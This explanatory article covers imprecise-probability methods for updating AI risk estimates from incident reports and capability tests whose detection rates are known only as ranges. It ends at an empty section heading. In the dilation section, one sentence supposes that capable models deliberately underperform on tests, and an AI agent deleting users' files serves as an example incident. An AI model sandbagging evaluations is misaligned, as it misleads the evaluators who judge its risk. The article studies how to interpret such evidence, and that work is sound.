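# Updating risk estimates when detection and reporting rates are known only as ranges

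## Why incident counts and test results need a model of detection

Bayesian updating is the standard way to revise the probability of a hypothesis when new data arrive. It combines the hypothesis's prior probability with the *likelihood*, which is the probability of the observed data if the hypothesis is true. In risk assessment, the likelihood usually depends on how the data were collected. An accident enters a database only if somebody notices and reports it, and a test finds a fault only some of the time. Analysts often know these reporting and detection rates only as ranges, such as 10% to 50%, so they have a set of likelihoods instead of the single one that Bayes' theorem requires. Statisticians, philosophers and economists have studied reasoning with sets of probabilities for decades, mostly under the name *imprecise probability*. The problem matters for artificial intelligence because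 much of the evidence about the risks of AI systems consists of incident reports and tests for dangerous capabilities.

Suppose a search of an incident database for cases of an AI agent deleting a user's files without permission returns three entries for the past year. Separately, evaluators test whether a new model can break into a computer network, and it fails. Whether three is a lot depends on how likely such incidents are to be noticed and reported, and whether the model's failure is reassuring depends on how likely the test was to reveal the ability if the model had it.

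Neither question has an answer yet. If three such incidents happen in a typical year and users report every one, the chance of finding exactly three entries is about 22% under the usual model for counts, explained below. If thirty happen in a typical year and users report one in ten, the chance is exactly the same. Choosing between these explanations therefore requires information beyond the three entries.

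The strength of the evidence from the failed test also depends on how likely the test was to detect the skill. If it would detect the skill nineteen times out of twenty, failure is strong evidence that the skill is missing. But if the evaluators prompted the model badly, or gave it ten minutes for a job that takes a day, a model with the skill would fail nearly as often as a model without it, so failure would be almost no evidence that the skill is missing.

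A few symbols keep these cases apart:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| d | *Detection rate*: the probability that a test reveals a capability that the system has |
| f | *False-alarm rate*: the probability that a test indicates a capability that the system lacks |
| λ (lambda) | *Incident rate*: the expected number of incidents, reported or not, per unit of time or use |
| r | *Reporting share*: the probability that an incident which occurs ends up in the record |
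| k | The number of reports in the record |
| T | The observation time (or amount of use) that the record covers |

In the first story about the database, λ = 3 and r = 1, while in the second, λ = 30 and r = 0.1. Both have k = 3 and T = 1 year.

### Updating with one likelihood

Bayes' theorem is easiest to use in terms of odds. Write H for the hypothesis that the model has the capability and E for the evidence. Then

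P(H | E) / P(not H | E) = [P(H) / P(not H)] × [P(E | H) / P(E | not H)]

The left side is the *posterior odds*, the odds after seeing the evidence. The right side is the *prior odds*, the odds before seeing it, multiplied by the *likelihood ratio*. The evidence affects the odds only through this ratio.

Suppose the evaluators start at a 20% probability that the model can break into the network, or odds of 1 to 4, and know from earlier trials that d = 0.8 and f = 0.05. A model with the skill fails the test with probability 1 − d = 0.2, and a model without it fails with probability 1 − f = 0.95, so the likelihood ratio for a failure is 0.2/0.95, or about 0.21. A failure therefore lowers the odds from 0.25 to about 0.053, and the probability from 20% to 5%. A pass has a likelihood ratio of d/f = 16 and would raise the probability to 80%. If d were also 0.05, the ratio would be 1 and the probability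 would stay at 20% whatever the result.

The likelihoods 0.2 and 0.95 need not sum to one. Walley (2002), in *Reconciling frequentist properties with the likelihood principle*, defines the likelihood function by holding the observed data fixed and letting the parameter vary. Under the likelihood principle, multiplying that function by any positive constant does not change the inferences, so only the ratios between hypotheses matter. An error that shrinks the likelihood by the same factor under every hypothesis is therefore harmless, but an error in d changes the ratio because it affects 1 − d and not 1 − f.

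Counts need a likelihood for every possible incident rate, and the usual choice is the *Poisson model*. It assumes that incidents happen independently of one another and at a steady average rate. If each incident also has the same independent chance r of reaching the record, the number of reports follows a Poisson distribution with mean rλT:

P(k | λ, r) = (rλT)^k · e^(−rλT) / k!

Both stories give 22% because rλT equals 3 in each. The formula contains r and λ only as a product, so the count alone could not separate them. The model's assumptions are also easy to break. One faulty software update can cause a cluster of incidents in a week, and a tool whose user base doubles will probably have more incidents per month without becoming more dangerous per use. Measuring T in hours of use instead of months helps with the growing user base, but not with the clusters.

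The analyst also needs a prior for λ, usually a *gamma distribution*, which is a flexible curve over the positive numbers. Its mean is a/b, where a is the shape parameter and b is the rate parameter. This prior carries about as much information as an incident count of a over b years of earlier observation. With full reporting, the posterior is also a gamma distribution, with shape a + k and rate b + T. Statisticians call a prior and sampling model that match in this way *conjugate*, and *Statistics and Imprecise Probabilities* (Augustin, 2022) lists the gamma–Poisson pair as the one for count data. If r is below 1 but known, the rate parameter becomes b + rT. For example, if half the incidents go unreported, a year of observation counts as half a year of full observation.

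With a = 1 and b = 1, and full reporting, the three entries give a posterior mean of (1 + 3)/(1 + 1) = 2 incidents a year. A colleague who starts with a = 1 and b = 0.1, a much vaguer prior with a mean of 10, gets 4/1.1, or about 3.6. Both priors are defensible, and a record of three incidents is too short to choose between them. Augustin points out that the prior parameters, which the researcher has to choose, influence the result substantially when the sample is small, and that this influence disappears with unlimited data.

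### Holding a set of probabilities

One response to the disagreement is to keep both priors and everything in between. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) motivates this with the question of why someone's degree of belief that the world will have warmed by more than four degrees by 2080 would be 0.75 rather than 0.75001. The entry describes a set of probability functions as a "credal committee", each member holding one precise opinion. The *lower probability* of an event is the smallest value that any member gives it, and the *upper probability* is the largest, so if the upper probability of H is 0.3, the lower probability of "not H" is 0.7.

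In a classic example from 1961, Daniel Ellsberg described an urn of ninety marbles, of which thirty are red and the rest are blue or yellow in unknown proportion. The probability of drawing red is exactly 1/3, but the probability of drawing blue could be anything from 0 to 2/3. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, and on "not red" than on "not blue". No single set of probabilities fits both choices, because the first requires red to be more likely than blue and the second requires the reverse. A person who accepts the whole range of probabilities for blue, and who dislikes bets with unknown odds, can make both choices without contradiction.

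Peter Walley, the statistician whose 1991 book gave the field much of its present form, interpreted the two numbers as betting prices. *Generalized Bayesian Inference under Prior-Data Conflict* (Walter, 2013) explains this interpretation. For a ticket that pays 1 if an event happens, the lower probability is the highest price a person would pay for it, and the upper probability is the lowest price they would sell it for. For a ticket on blue, those prices are 0 and 2/3, and the person declines to trade at prices in between. An ordinary Bayesian has the same price for buying and selling.

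The interval leaves out some information. In the urn, the probabilities of blue and yellow each range from 0 to 2/3, but they add up to exactly 2/3 for every member of the committee. Someone who kept only the intervals would lose that link and might consider urns with no blue or yellow marbles. So the calculation has to use the whole set, with the interval taken at the end. Incident data have a similar link, since any one value of r applies to every candidate value of λ.

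Robust Bayesians use sets of distributions to check how far an answer depends on its assumptions, and they regard each member of a set as a plausible candidate for the one correct distribution. Walley does not assume that any member is plausible on its own. The robust Bayesian reading seems natural for a reporting share, because somebody with unlimited access could count all the incidents and work out r. It is less obvious that a correct prior on λ exists.

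### The generalized Bayes rule

The *generalized Bayes rule* updates a set of probability distributions by computing the ordinary conditional probability P(A and B)/P(B) for every distribution in the set and reporting the minimum and maximum. Gong and Meng (2017) define it this way in *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* and describe it as one of the most widely used rules for updating sets, though others exist.

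Suppose the evaluators in the network test (d = 0.8, f = 0.05) cannot agree on a prior of 20% and accept anything from 10% to 30%. If the test detects nothing, the lowest prior gives a posterior of 2.3% and the highest gives 8.3%. These are the *lower posterior* and the *upper posterior*, and every prior in between gives a posterior between them.

Nothing in the recipe requires the likelihood to stay fixed while the prior varies. Caprio, Sale and colleagues (2023), in *A Novel Bayes' Theorem for Upper Probabilities*, let both vary. With θ for the unknown quantity, p for a prior and L for a likelihood function, each allowed pair gives the set A of parameter values a posterior probability of

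P(A | data) = [sum of L(θ)p(θ) over θ in A] / [sum of L(θ)p(θ) over all θ]

with integrals instead of sums when θ is continuous. The lower and upper posteriors are the smallest and largest values of this fraction over all allowed pairs. Caprio and colleagues also prove a shortcut for the upper one. It uses the highest allowed likelihood for every θ inside A and the lowest for every θ outside, and it gives the exact answer if the upper prior probability meets a condition that they call concavity. The shortcut treats the likelihood at each θ as free to go to its own extreme. A reporting share that is unknown but common to all values of λ does not allow that freedom, so there the shortcut can overstate the width of the range, and the safe procedure is to run through the values of r one by one.

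An old puzzle discussed by Gong and Meng shows how an unknown likelihood can make a risk estimate imprecise even when the prior is known. Three prisoners, A, B and C, await execution, and the authorities will parole one of them, picked at random, so each has a prior survival probability of 1/3. A asks the guard to name one of the other two who will die, and the guard truthfully answers "B". If C gets the parole, the guard has to name B. If A gets it, the guard can name either B or C, and the puzzle doesn't specify how he chooses. Let q be the probability that he names B in that case. By Bayes' theorem, A's survival probability is then q/(1 + q). This equals 1/3, the same as the prior, if q = 1/2, but it can be anywhere from 0 to 1/2 if q can be anywhere from 0 to 1. The guard is a reporting process, and because A doesn't know his reporting habits, A can only narrow his survival probability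 to that range, even though the report is true.

### Where the sets came from

Robust statisticians came to use sets of likelihoods because they worried about models that are slightly wrong. Augustin illustrates this with a normal and a Cauchy distribution, whose bell curves look much alike on a plot. The average of a normal sample settles down as the sample grows, but the average of a million Cauchy observations is as scattered as a single one. In *Minimax tests and the Neyman-Pearson lemma for capacities*, Huber and Strassen (1973) asked how to test between two hypotheses that are only approximately known, each surrounded by a neighbourhood of nearby distributions. Under a condition on the shape of the neighbourhoods, the test with the best worst case is an ordinary test between one fixed distribution from each. The simplest neighbourhood gives the model weight 1 − ε and any other distribution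 weight ε. An evaluator who sets the detection rate d at 0.8 and ε at 0.1 gets a range of 0.72 to 0.82 for the detection rate.

Walley started from the prices a person quotes for bets. If someone else can combine bets at those prices so that the person is certain to lose money, the person has made a mistake. Walter reports a theorem that this is impossible exactly when at least one ordinary probability distribution is compatible with all the prices. Sets of distributions therefore follow from the betting account and need not be assumed, and the same reasoning applies to prices conditional on a hypothesis. Economists arrived at sets of distributions through Ellsberg's urn and the study of choice when the odds are unknown, a condition they call *ambiguity*. Caprio and colleagues draw on this work to motivate sets of likelihoods, and they warn that Bayesian inference with a wrong likelihood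 can be inconsistent, meaning that it may not converge on the truth however much data arrives.

### Imprecision in the prior, the data and the likelihood

In another talk, Augustin separates imprecision in the model from imprecision in the data. The model can be imprecise in its prior or its likelihood. These kinds of imprecision need different remedies, so it helps to know which is present.

The two colleagues' different gamma distributions are an example of imprecision in the prior. If every incident were reported, another ten years of records would bring their estimates close together, provided neither started from an extreme prior.

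Imprecision in the data means that the observation itself is a set of possibilities. Suppose the third database entry describes an agent that "lost" a user's files, and the text leaves open whether the agent deleted them or the disk failed. Then the incident count k is either 2 or 3, and the analyst must carry both values through the calculation or justify choosing one. Asking the person who filed the report might settle it. Augustin distinguishes this from an observation that is a set by nature. Walter's example of a set-valued answer is a poll in which undecided voters name all the parties they are still considering. The set accurately describes the voter's view, so further questions would not narrow it.

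The likelihood is imprecise because the detection rate d and the reporting rate r are known only as ranges. Even if analysts agree on the prior and every report is clear, they may not know what share of incidents was reported. More reports of the same kind do not obviously help, because they narrow the estimate of the product rλ without separating r from the incident rate λ.

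## One test result when the detection rate is a range

The failed network test lowered the probability that the model could break in from 20% to 5%, but that calculation used a detection rate of exactly 0.8 from earlier trials. Suppose the evaluators now discover that those trials used a much easier network. They have no time to run new ones, and they are confident only that the detection rate d is between 0.3 and 0.9. The prior and the false-alarm rate remain 20% and 5%. The generalized Bayes rule still gives an answer, and because there are only two hypotheses (the model has the capability or lacks it), we can find it with a few lines of algebra.

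### The lower and upper posterior

Write p for the prior probability of the capability and R for the likelihood ratio of the test result. Turning the odds form of Bayes' theorem back into a probability gives

P(capability | result) = pR / (pR + 1 − p)

This fraction increases with R, so the smallest allowed R gives the lower posterior and the largest gives the upper posterior. For a given prior, both depend only on the range of R, so two tests with very different values of d and f give the same lower and upper posteriors if their likelihood ratios cover the same range.

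As before, R is d/f for a positive result and (1 − d)/(1 − f) for a negative one. If any allowed d can occur together with any allowed f, the extremes are as follows:

| Result | Smallest R | Largest R |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | lowest d / highest f | highest d / lowest f |
| Negative | (1 − highest d) / (1 − lowest f) | (1 − lowest d) / (1 − highest f) |

In the evaluators' case, f stays at 0.05, so R for a positive result runs from 0.3/0.05 = 6 to 0.9/0.05 = 18. The prior odds of 0.25 become odds between 1.5 and 4.5, or a probability between 0.60 and 0.82. For a negative result, R runs from 0.1/0.95 (about 0.11) to 0.7/0.95 (about 0.74), and the probability is between 0.026 and 0.156.

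A positive result at least triples the probability wherever d lies in its range, so it is strong evidence. A negative result might cut the probability to under 3%, or only to about 16%, a reduction that hardly justifies running the test. The uncertainty about d changes the posterior odds by a factor of up to 3 after a positive result and up to 7 after a negative one, whatever the prior.

The difference arises because the strength of a negative result depends on 1 − d, the chance of missing a capability that is there. Raising d from 0.9 to 0.99 barely affects a positive result (R goes from 18 to 19.8), but it makes a negative result ten times stronger. Raising the false-alarm rate f from 0.01 to 0.05 makes a positive result five times weaker but weakens a negative result by only about 4%. So evaluators should focus on d if they expect to rely on negative results, and on f if they expect to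 act on positive ones.

Someone who wants reassurance from a negative result also needs only the low end of the range, because the upper posterior depends on the lowest plausible d. To bring the upper posterior from 20% down to 5%, the evaluators would have to show that d is at least 0.8. To bring it down to 1%, they would have to show that d is at least about 0.96.

### Splitting a hypothesis into versions

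An evaluator can remove the uncertainty about d by splitting the capability hypothesis into two versions, each with a single likelihood, but adding the evidence for the two is a mistake. For example, the model might have the capability in both versions, with a test that suits it well in one (d = 0.9) and badly in the other (d = 0.3). Halpern and Pucella use a story about coins to show the problem in *Evidence with Uncertain Likelihoods*.

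Alice has a double-headed coin and Bob has a fair one. Zoe secretly picks one of the coins and tosses it, and it lands heads. Halpern and Pucella measure how strongly this supports each hypothesis using a *weight of evidence*, which they take from the statistician Glenn Shafer. It is the likelihood of the observation under one hypothesis divided by the sum of its likelihoods under all of them. The weight for Alice's coin is 1/(1 + 1/2) = 2/3.

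Now suppose Alice owns two coins, the double-headed one and one that lands heads three times in four, and nobody knows which she gave to Zoe. Splitting "Alice's coin" into two hypotheses gives likelihoods of 1, 3/4 and 1/2, and equal priors then give weights of 4/9, 3/9 and 2/9. The first two add up to 7/9 for Alice, which is more than 2/3, so the evidence for Alice's coin seems to have grown because her coin might be less biased.

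The error is clear when we use the weight to update a prior. Suppose the prior probability that Zoe picked Alice's coin is 1%. A weight of 7/9 then gives a posterior of 3.4%. But the posterior would be 2.0% if Alice certainly handed over the double-headed coin and 1.5% if she certainly handed over the other one. However the 1% divides between her two coins, the posterior stays between 1.5% and 2.0%, so 3.4% is impossible. The sum of 7/9 would be the right posterior for someone who began with equal probabilities for all three coins, and therefore with a prior of 2/3 that Zoe picked Alice's coin.

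The same mistake can make a failed test count as evidence that the model has the capability. Suppose an evaluator thinks of two reasons the network test might miss a capable model, a poor prompt and a short time limit, and each would give d = 0.3. If the evaluator treats them as separate hypotheses and adds their weights after the model fails, the hypotheses that the model is capable make up 1.4/(1.4 + 0.95), or about 0.6, of the total weight. A prior of 20% would then rise to 27%, whereas either explanation alone would lower it to about 16%.

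Halpern and Pucella's remedy is to compute a separate weight for each compatible likelihood (2/3 and 3/5 in the second coin story), update the prior with each, and report the range of results. They also show that if the likelihoods under different hypotheses vary freely, this method gives the same bounds as splitting the hypotheses by version and considering every way of dividing the prior among the versions. In that case, a range for d is equivalent to a precise likelihood for each version of the test, with no assumption about how probable the versions are.

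Halpern and Pucella also give general formulas for the bounds. The upper posterior of a hypothesis combines its highest weight with the lowest weight of every rival, and the lower posterior does the reverse. These bounds are exact for two hypotheses whose likelihoods vary independently, but can be too wide for three or more. In Halpern and Pucella's example, three hypotheses are equally probable, and the probability of an observation X under each is either 1/3 or 2/3. After X, the posterior of any one hypothesis can be anywhere from 1/5 to 1/2, but the formulas give 1/6 to 5/9. The formulas are too wide because each weight is a likelihood divided by the sum of all the likelihoods, so two rivals can't both have their lowest weights at once. Each reaches its lowest only when its own likelihood is low and the other's is high. Evaluators would meet this problem if they graded a capability as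 absent, partial or full, but not if they only asked whether it is present.

### Linked and unlinked ranges

So far d and f could each take any value in their own range, but often one underlying fact sets both, which rules out some combinations. Halpern and Pucella illustrate this by giving Bob a second coin as well, which lands heads one time in three. If Alice and Bob choose their coins independently, there are four possible combinations, and the likelihood ratio for heads in favour of Alice runs from 1.5 to 3. If they agree beforehand to hand over either her double-headed coin and his fair one or both their second coins, only two combinations remain, with ratios of 2 and 2.25. With even prior odds, the posterior for Alice ranges from 0.60 to 0.75 if they choose independently and from 0.67 to 0.69 if they agree, although each coin's possible biases are the same in both cases.

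Ranges are *unlinked* when every combination of their values is possible and *linked* when only some are. Halpern and Pucella prove that splitting each hypothesis separately can represent a set of likelihoods only if the set is unlinked. Their more realistic linked example is a robot whose distance sensor came from one of two factories, one of which makes more reliable sensors. The robot uses the same sensor for every reading, so its likelihoods must all be those of the same factory's sensors.

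Raising the scoring threshold in a capability test lowers both d and f. Suppose the network test produces a score, and the evaluators report a positive result if the score exceeds some threshold. A lenient threshold catches most capable models but also flags some incapable ones, say with d = 0.9 and f = 0.10. A strict threshold misses many capable models but rarely raises a false alarm, say with d = 0.3 and f = 0.01. A safety team receives a positive report that doesn't give the threshold.

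The likelihood ratio is 9 if the threshold was lenient and 30 if it was strict, so a prior of 20% gives a posterior between 0.69 and 0.88. If the team recorded only that d lies between 0.3 and 0.9 and f between 0.01 and 0.10, and treated these ranges as unlinked, it would get ratios from 3 to 90 and posteriors from 0.43 to 0.96. Neither threshold produces either extreme. A ratio of 3 requires a test that misses most capable models and still raises many false alarms, and a ratio of 90 requires one that catches most capable models and raises few false alarms.

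After a negative result, the link between d and f makes little difference because 1 − f is close to one in every case. The posterior ranges from 0.027 to 0.150 with the link and from 0.025 to 0.163 without it. Sometimes there is no link. If d is uncertain because nobody knows how well the evaluators prompted the model, and f is uncertain because an automatic grader sometimes misreads logs, the causes are separate and the unlinked calculation is correct. Where a link does exist, the easiest improvement is to find out the fact behind it, because a team that learns the threshold has a single likelihood ratio instead of a range.

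### A range of priors as well

The evaluators may also disagree about the prior. If they accept any prior from 10% to 30%, with d between 0.3 and 0.9 and f = 0.05, the posterior ranges from 0.40 to 0.89 after a positive result and from 0.012 to 0.24 after a negative one. Each upper figure combines the highest prior with the largest likelihood ratio for that result, and each lower figure combines the lowest prior with the smallest.

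The theorem by Caprio and colleagues gives the same figures for two hypotheses, where its concavity condition for an exact answer always holds. Joseph Kadane and Larry Wasserman proved a version in 1990 for a set of priors and one precise likelihood. Caprio and colleagues' theorem uses likelihoods directly instead of weights, so it gives the correct upper posterior of 1/2 in Halpern and Pucella's example with three hypotheses. But with the unknown threshold, where the likelihoods are linked, it would use the impossible ratio of 90.

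Caprio and colleagues suggest applying the theorem to *contaminated* priors and likelihoods, each surrounded by the ε-neighbourhood used in robust statistics. In the original network test, setting ε to 0.1 throughout gives d its earlier range of 0.72 to 0.82, the prior a range of 0.18 to 0.28 and f a range of 0.045 to 0.145. The posterior probability after a positive result, previously exactly 0.80, now ranges from 0.52 to 0.88. After a negative result it is between 0.040 and 0.113 instead of 0.05. Most of the extra width after a positive result comes from f, because an ε of 0.1 lets the false-alarm rate nearly triple but changes the detection rate by at most a tenth.

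Another result in the same paper is that the updated upper probability still meets the concavity condition, so each update can start from the result of the last. This is convenient for a series of tests, but updating on one test at a time lets the unknown detection rate d take a different value at each step, which is wrong if all the tests share the same rate.

### When every result widens the range

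In the first example, a positive result turned a single prior of 0.20 into a range from 0.60 to 0.82. The evaluators lost precision but learned a good deal, since even the lowest value is far above the prior. Now suppose they can't exclude a very low detection rate, so d lies between 0.02 and 0.9, with f still at 0.05. The likelihood ratio for a positive result then runs from 0.4 to 18, and the posterior from 0.09 to 0.82. For a negative result, the ratio runs from 0.105 to 1.03, and the posterior from 0.026 to 0.205. The evaluators therefore know before running the test that either result will replace their prior of 0.20 with a range that contains it.

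This is *dilation*. Gong and Meng define it as the case in which the range of probabilities after an observation contains the range before it, whichever outcome occurs, and they call it strict if the new range extends further at both ends. A posterior equals the prior exactly when R = 1, so the new range contains the prior if the smallest R is at most 1 and the largest is at least 1. For a positive result, this means that the lowest d is at most f and the highest d is at least f. The same requirement follows for a negative result, with 1 − d and 1 − f in place of d and f. Dilation therefore occurs exactly when the range of d contains f, and it is strict when f is not at either end of that range.

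If f is also a range and can vary independently of the detection rate, dilation occurs when the two ranges overlap. The condition is the same for a range of priors, as long as any allowed prior can go with any allowed likelihood. If either test result causes dilation, so does the other, so a negative result can't widen the range around the prior while a positive one moves the whole range upwards.

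A detection rate below the false-alarm rate means that capable models set off the test less often than incapable ones. This could happen if capable models deliberately underperform and incapable ones occasionally pass by luck or through grading errors. Evaluators can rule this out without an accurate estimate of d. If they could show only that d is at least 0.1, a positive result would raise the probability to at least 0.33, and a negative one would lower it to 0.19 or less. The guaranteed reduction after a negative result is tiny, but dilation would no longer occur.

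Dilation is not always severe. In the example, the upper posterior after a negative result is only half a percentage point above the prior, while the lower posterior is far below it. A positive result is a much bigger problem, because the posterior then ranges from 0.09 to 0.82, which hardly constrains a decision.

### Whether information can hurt

Critics of sets of probabilities regard dilation as a serious defect because it seems to violate two principles that hold for a single probability distribution. The first is that the prior is the average of the possible posteriors, weighted by the probability of each result, so if one result raises the probability, another must lower it. The second is that free information can't have negative value, because a person can ignore it.

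Suppose an urn holds equal numbers of red and blue balls, and a ticket pays $20 if a ball drawn from it matches the colour printed on the ticket. The chance of winning is exactly one half. Before the payout, a message names the ball's colour, but the probability that the message is truthful may be anything from 0.2 to 0.8. Whether the message is "red" or "blue", the probability that the ball is red then ranges from 0.2 to 0.8. Someone who is neutral about ordinary risk but judges a bet by the lowest probability of winning that the range allows would value the ticket at $10 before the message and $4 after it, whatever the colours on the ticket and in the message. Such a person should pay up to $6 not to hear the message.

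One reply is that dilation can arise only under a specific condition. As Gong and Meng report, Teddy Seidenfeld and Larry Wasserman proved in 1993 that under the generalized Bayes rule, dilation requires the set of probabilities to include at least one distribution in which the observation and the event are independent. In the capability test, that is the distribution with d = f, under which the result carries no information. In the urn, it is the one in which the message is truthful half the time. Dilation therefore occurs only when a person has not ruled out that the evidence is worthless. Strict dilation in a two-outcome test also means that the person has not ruled out that the evidence is misleading.

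Another of Gong and Meng's examples suggests that the earlier precision can be less impressive than it looks. Two patients in a clinical trial, Oreta and Tang, will receive treatments I and II, with a fair draw deciding who gets which. Before the draw, the probability that Oreta improves more than Tang is one half by symmetry, whichever treatment is better. Once Tang turns out to have treatment I, the probability could be anything from 0 to 1, because nobody knows which treatment is better. Keeping it at one half would be odd, since nobody has ever had evidence that the treatments are equally good.

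Gong and Meng criticize the generalized Bayes rule for taking its extremes from assumptions that can't hold together. In the capability test, the lower posterior after a positive result (0.09) comes from d = 0.02, and the lower posterior after a negative result (0.026) comes from d = 0.9. For any one value of d, the two posteriors, weighted by the probability of each result, average to 0.20, as probability requires. So the two ranges don't imply that the probability of the capability could fall below 0.1 whichever result the test gives. Each posterior has to stay tied to the value of d that produces it. Gong and Meng describe the rule's choice of a new distribution for each observation as overfitting.

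How much dilation matters also depends on what the range stands for. If it approximates some true probability, an observation that is certain to widen it is counterproductive. If it stands for betting prices, a wider range only means that the person will decline more bets, which is not inconsistent. Under the betting reading, the unacceptable failure is *sure loss*, in which every possible observation moves the whole range above its old position, or every one moves it below. Bets placed before and after the observation could then add up to a certain loss. Gong and Meng show that the generalized Bayes rule never leads to sure loss. If every lower posterior were above the lower prior, the distribution that gives the lower prior would have posteriors all higher than its own prior, which is impossible because they must average to it. The same argument shows that the rule can't narrow a range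 after every possible observation. Two rival rules give narrower ranges, but both produce sure loss in the three prisoners puzzle.

These replies explain dilation, but the person with the ticket still values it at $4 after any message. For them, the dispute is about when to decide. Suppose they commit beforehand to keeping a red ticket whatever the message is. Every distribution in the set gives red a prior probability of one half, so the plan has a worst-case value of $10. If they reconsider after hearing the message, the worst case drops to $4. Keeping to the plan avoids this drop, but it requires them to value the ticket partly by what it would have paid if the message had been different, which many theorists find hard to accept once the message has arrived. Reconsidering lets them judge the ticket by the facts as they now stand, but then free information lowers its value. Someone who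 judges bets by the worst case can't in general avoid both problems.

### An experiment with unreliable messages

In *Ambiguous Information and Dilation*, Shishkin and Ortoleva (2019) tested whether people behave as if their probabilities dilate. They offered 91 Princeton undergraduates bets much like the ticket. Each subject picked a colour and compared a $20 bet on it with a list of sure amounts from $0 to $20. The amount at which the subject switched from the bet to the money measured how much they valued the bet. In the main questions, the urn held 50 balls of each of two colours.

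For the questions with a message, the computer drew a ball from the urn and then a chip from a bag of 100 chips in two colours. Subjects weren't told the mix of chips. The chip's colour determined whether the message named the ball's true colour or the wrong one. Subjects had to click on the named colour before they could go on, so they couldn't overlook the message. They then picked a colour again, with the option to switch, and valued the bet again. A separate question measured what they would pay to get or avoid the message by having them choose between playing with and without it as the prize rose or fell by up to $5.

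Shishkin and Ortoleva also sorted the subjects by their attitude to unknown odds, by comparing what they would pay for a bet on the urn with the known mix and for one on an urn with an unknown mix. After dropping two subjects who had repeatedly chosen plainly inferior options, they had 35 who disliked unknown odds, 37 who were neutral and 17 who liked them. The theory predicts that subjects who dislike unknown odds will value the bet less after either message, and that subjects who like them will value it more. The prediction is the same whether people keep every prior, as under the generalized Bayes rule, or use maximum-likelihood updating, which keeps only the priors that give the observed event the highest probability (Cheng 2021, *Relative Maximum Likelihood Updating of Ambiguous Beliefs*). Each message in this design has a probability of one half under every prior, so maximum-likelihood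 updating keeps them all too.

Among the subjects who disliked unknown odds, 57% valued the bet exactly the same before and after the message, and only 31% lowered their value. About half put no value on the message, and 37% would have paid to avoid it. After Shishkin and Ortoleva excluded two outliers, subjects with a stronger dislike of unknown odds didn't lower their values more. The subjects who liked unknown odds came closer to the prediction. After the message, 59% of them valued the bet more, and the group's average value rose by $2.20. But most of them would not pay to receive the message, although the theory predicts they would. *Ambiguous information and dilation* (Shishkin and Ortoleva, 2023), the journal version, has the same main finding.

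The groups are small, especially the 17 subjects who liked unknown odds. Shishkin and Ortoleva acknowledge that this group's apparent reaction may be partly an artefact. Each subject's first answer is used to measure both attitude and change, so someone who carelessly undervalued the first bet would look like a person who likes unknown odds and whose value rose after the message. Error is a less plausible explanation for the lack of a drop in value among the subjects who disliked unknown odds, because most of them gave identical answers to two separate questions.

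Shishkin and Ortoleva offer two explanations, which the data can't distinguish. The subjects may follow a different updating rule, perhaps one that sticks to the plan that looked best before the message. This would leave the value cautious subjects place on the bet unchanged and raise the value others place on it. Or the subjects may use the standard rules but choose to ignore messages that can only make a bet look worse. In either case, the cautious subjects valued the bet as if the message were truthful exactly half the time, as would an ordinary Bayesian with no opinion about the chips.

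The experiment is evidence about how people react to such messages, but it doesn't settle how they should. A sensible person might ignore a message that, for all anyone knows, is as likely to be false as true. An evaluator who ignored a capability test for the same reason would be assuming that d equals f, which a few trials on a model with a confirmed capability could check.

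## Several test results: one unknown detection rate or a different one each time

When one result leaves a wide range of risk estimates, evaluators can run the test again. Suppose they test the same model on the network five times, and it breaks in once and fails four times. To combine the results, they have to decide whether the detection rate d has a single unknown value between 0.3 and 0.9 in all five tests or can vary within that range, for example from 0.9 on Monday to 0.3 on Tuesday. The two assumptions give quite different posteriors.

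### The same coin or a new one

Halpern and Pucella illustrate the choice with Alice's two coins, one double-headed and one that lands heads three times in four, and Bob's single fair coin. This time Zoe tosses twice. In one version, she takes a coin from Alice or Bob and tosses it both times. In the other, she first decides whose coins to use. If she picks Alice's, she asks Alice for a coin before each toss and may get a different one the second time.

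Suppose Zoe is equally likely to pick Alice or Bob, and the tosses land heads, then tails. If she used the same coin for both tosses, it can't be the double-headed one. Alice's other coin gives this sequence with probability 3/4 × 1/4 = 3/16 and Bob's gives it with probability 1/4, so the posterior probability that she picked Alice is at most 3/7, or about 0.43. If Zoe asked for a new coin each time, Alice might have supplied the double-headed coin for the first toss and the other for the second. Heads then tails would then have probability 1 × 1/4 = 1/4, the same as with Bob's coin, so the upper limit on the posterior rises to 0.50.

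After two heads, both assumptions give the same range, from 9/13 (about 0.69) to 0.80. Each extreme comes from using the same one of Alice's coins twice, which both assumptions allow. The bounds differ only when the results are mixed.

Halpern and Pucella think the same-coin version, which assumes one unknown detection rate for every test, is right in most cases they could think of, but they suspect the version that lets the rate differ each time is sometimes appropriate. The second version could well suit some capability testing, because evaluators often change the prompt, the tools or the time limit between attempts.

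### One positive and four negative results

If one value of d applies to all five network tests, the likelihood ratio for the whole record is

R = d(1 − d)⁴ / [f(1 − f)⁴]

With f = 0.05, the likelihood ratio is about 1.77 at d = 0.3 and about 0.002 at d = 0.9. A prior of 0.20 becomes 0.31 at d = 0.3 and 0.0006 at d = 0.9, and values of d between these give posteriors between 0.31 and 0.0006.

If d can change from test to test, the posterior is highest when d is 0.9 for the success and 0.3 for each failure. R is then about 5.3 and the posterior is 0.57. The lowest posterior, 0.0002, comes from using 0.3 for the success and 0.9 for each failure. In one intermediate case, d always lies within 0.1 of a common value, which can be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.8.

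| How d behaves across the five tests | Lower posterior | Upper posterior |
|---|---|---|
| One unknown value | 0.0006 | 0.31 |
| Within 0.1 of an unknown common value | 0.0004 | 0.42 |
| Any value in the range each time | 0.0002 | 0.57 |

The lower posteriors are all close to zero, so the choice matters mostly to someone worried that the model has the capability. An upper posterior of 0.57 requires the test to have been at its most sensitive only on the attempt that succeeded, which would happen if someone wrote a good prompt for the third attempt and poor ones for the others. If the evaluators used the same prompt throughout, 0.31 is the better figure.

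The lower end of the fixed-rate range has a different weakness. It comes from d = 0.9, and a capable model with that detection rate would produce exactly one success in five tests less than once in 2,000 sets of five. The generalized Bayes rule still keeps that value. Whether to drop values that fit the data so badly is a separate question.

More tests don't necessarily narrow either range. With two positives and eight negatives, the upper posterior rises to 0.44 for a fixed d and 0.88 for a varying one, while both lower posteriors fall even closer to zero. Some of that rise is reasonable, since a 20% rate of positive results is closer to a detection rate of 0.3 than to a false-alarm rate of 0.05. With a varying d, though, each extra result also adds another value of d that can be set to make the bound more extreme.

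### Fixed urns and changing urns

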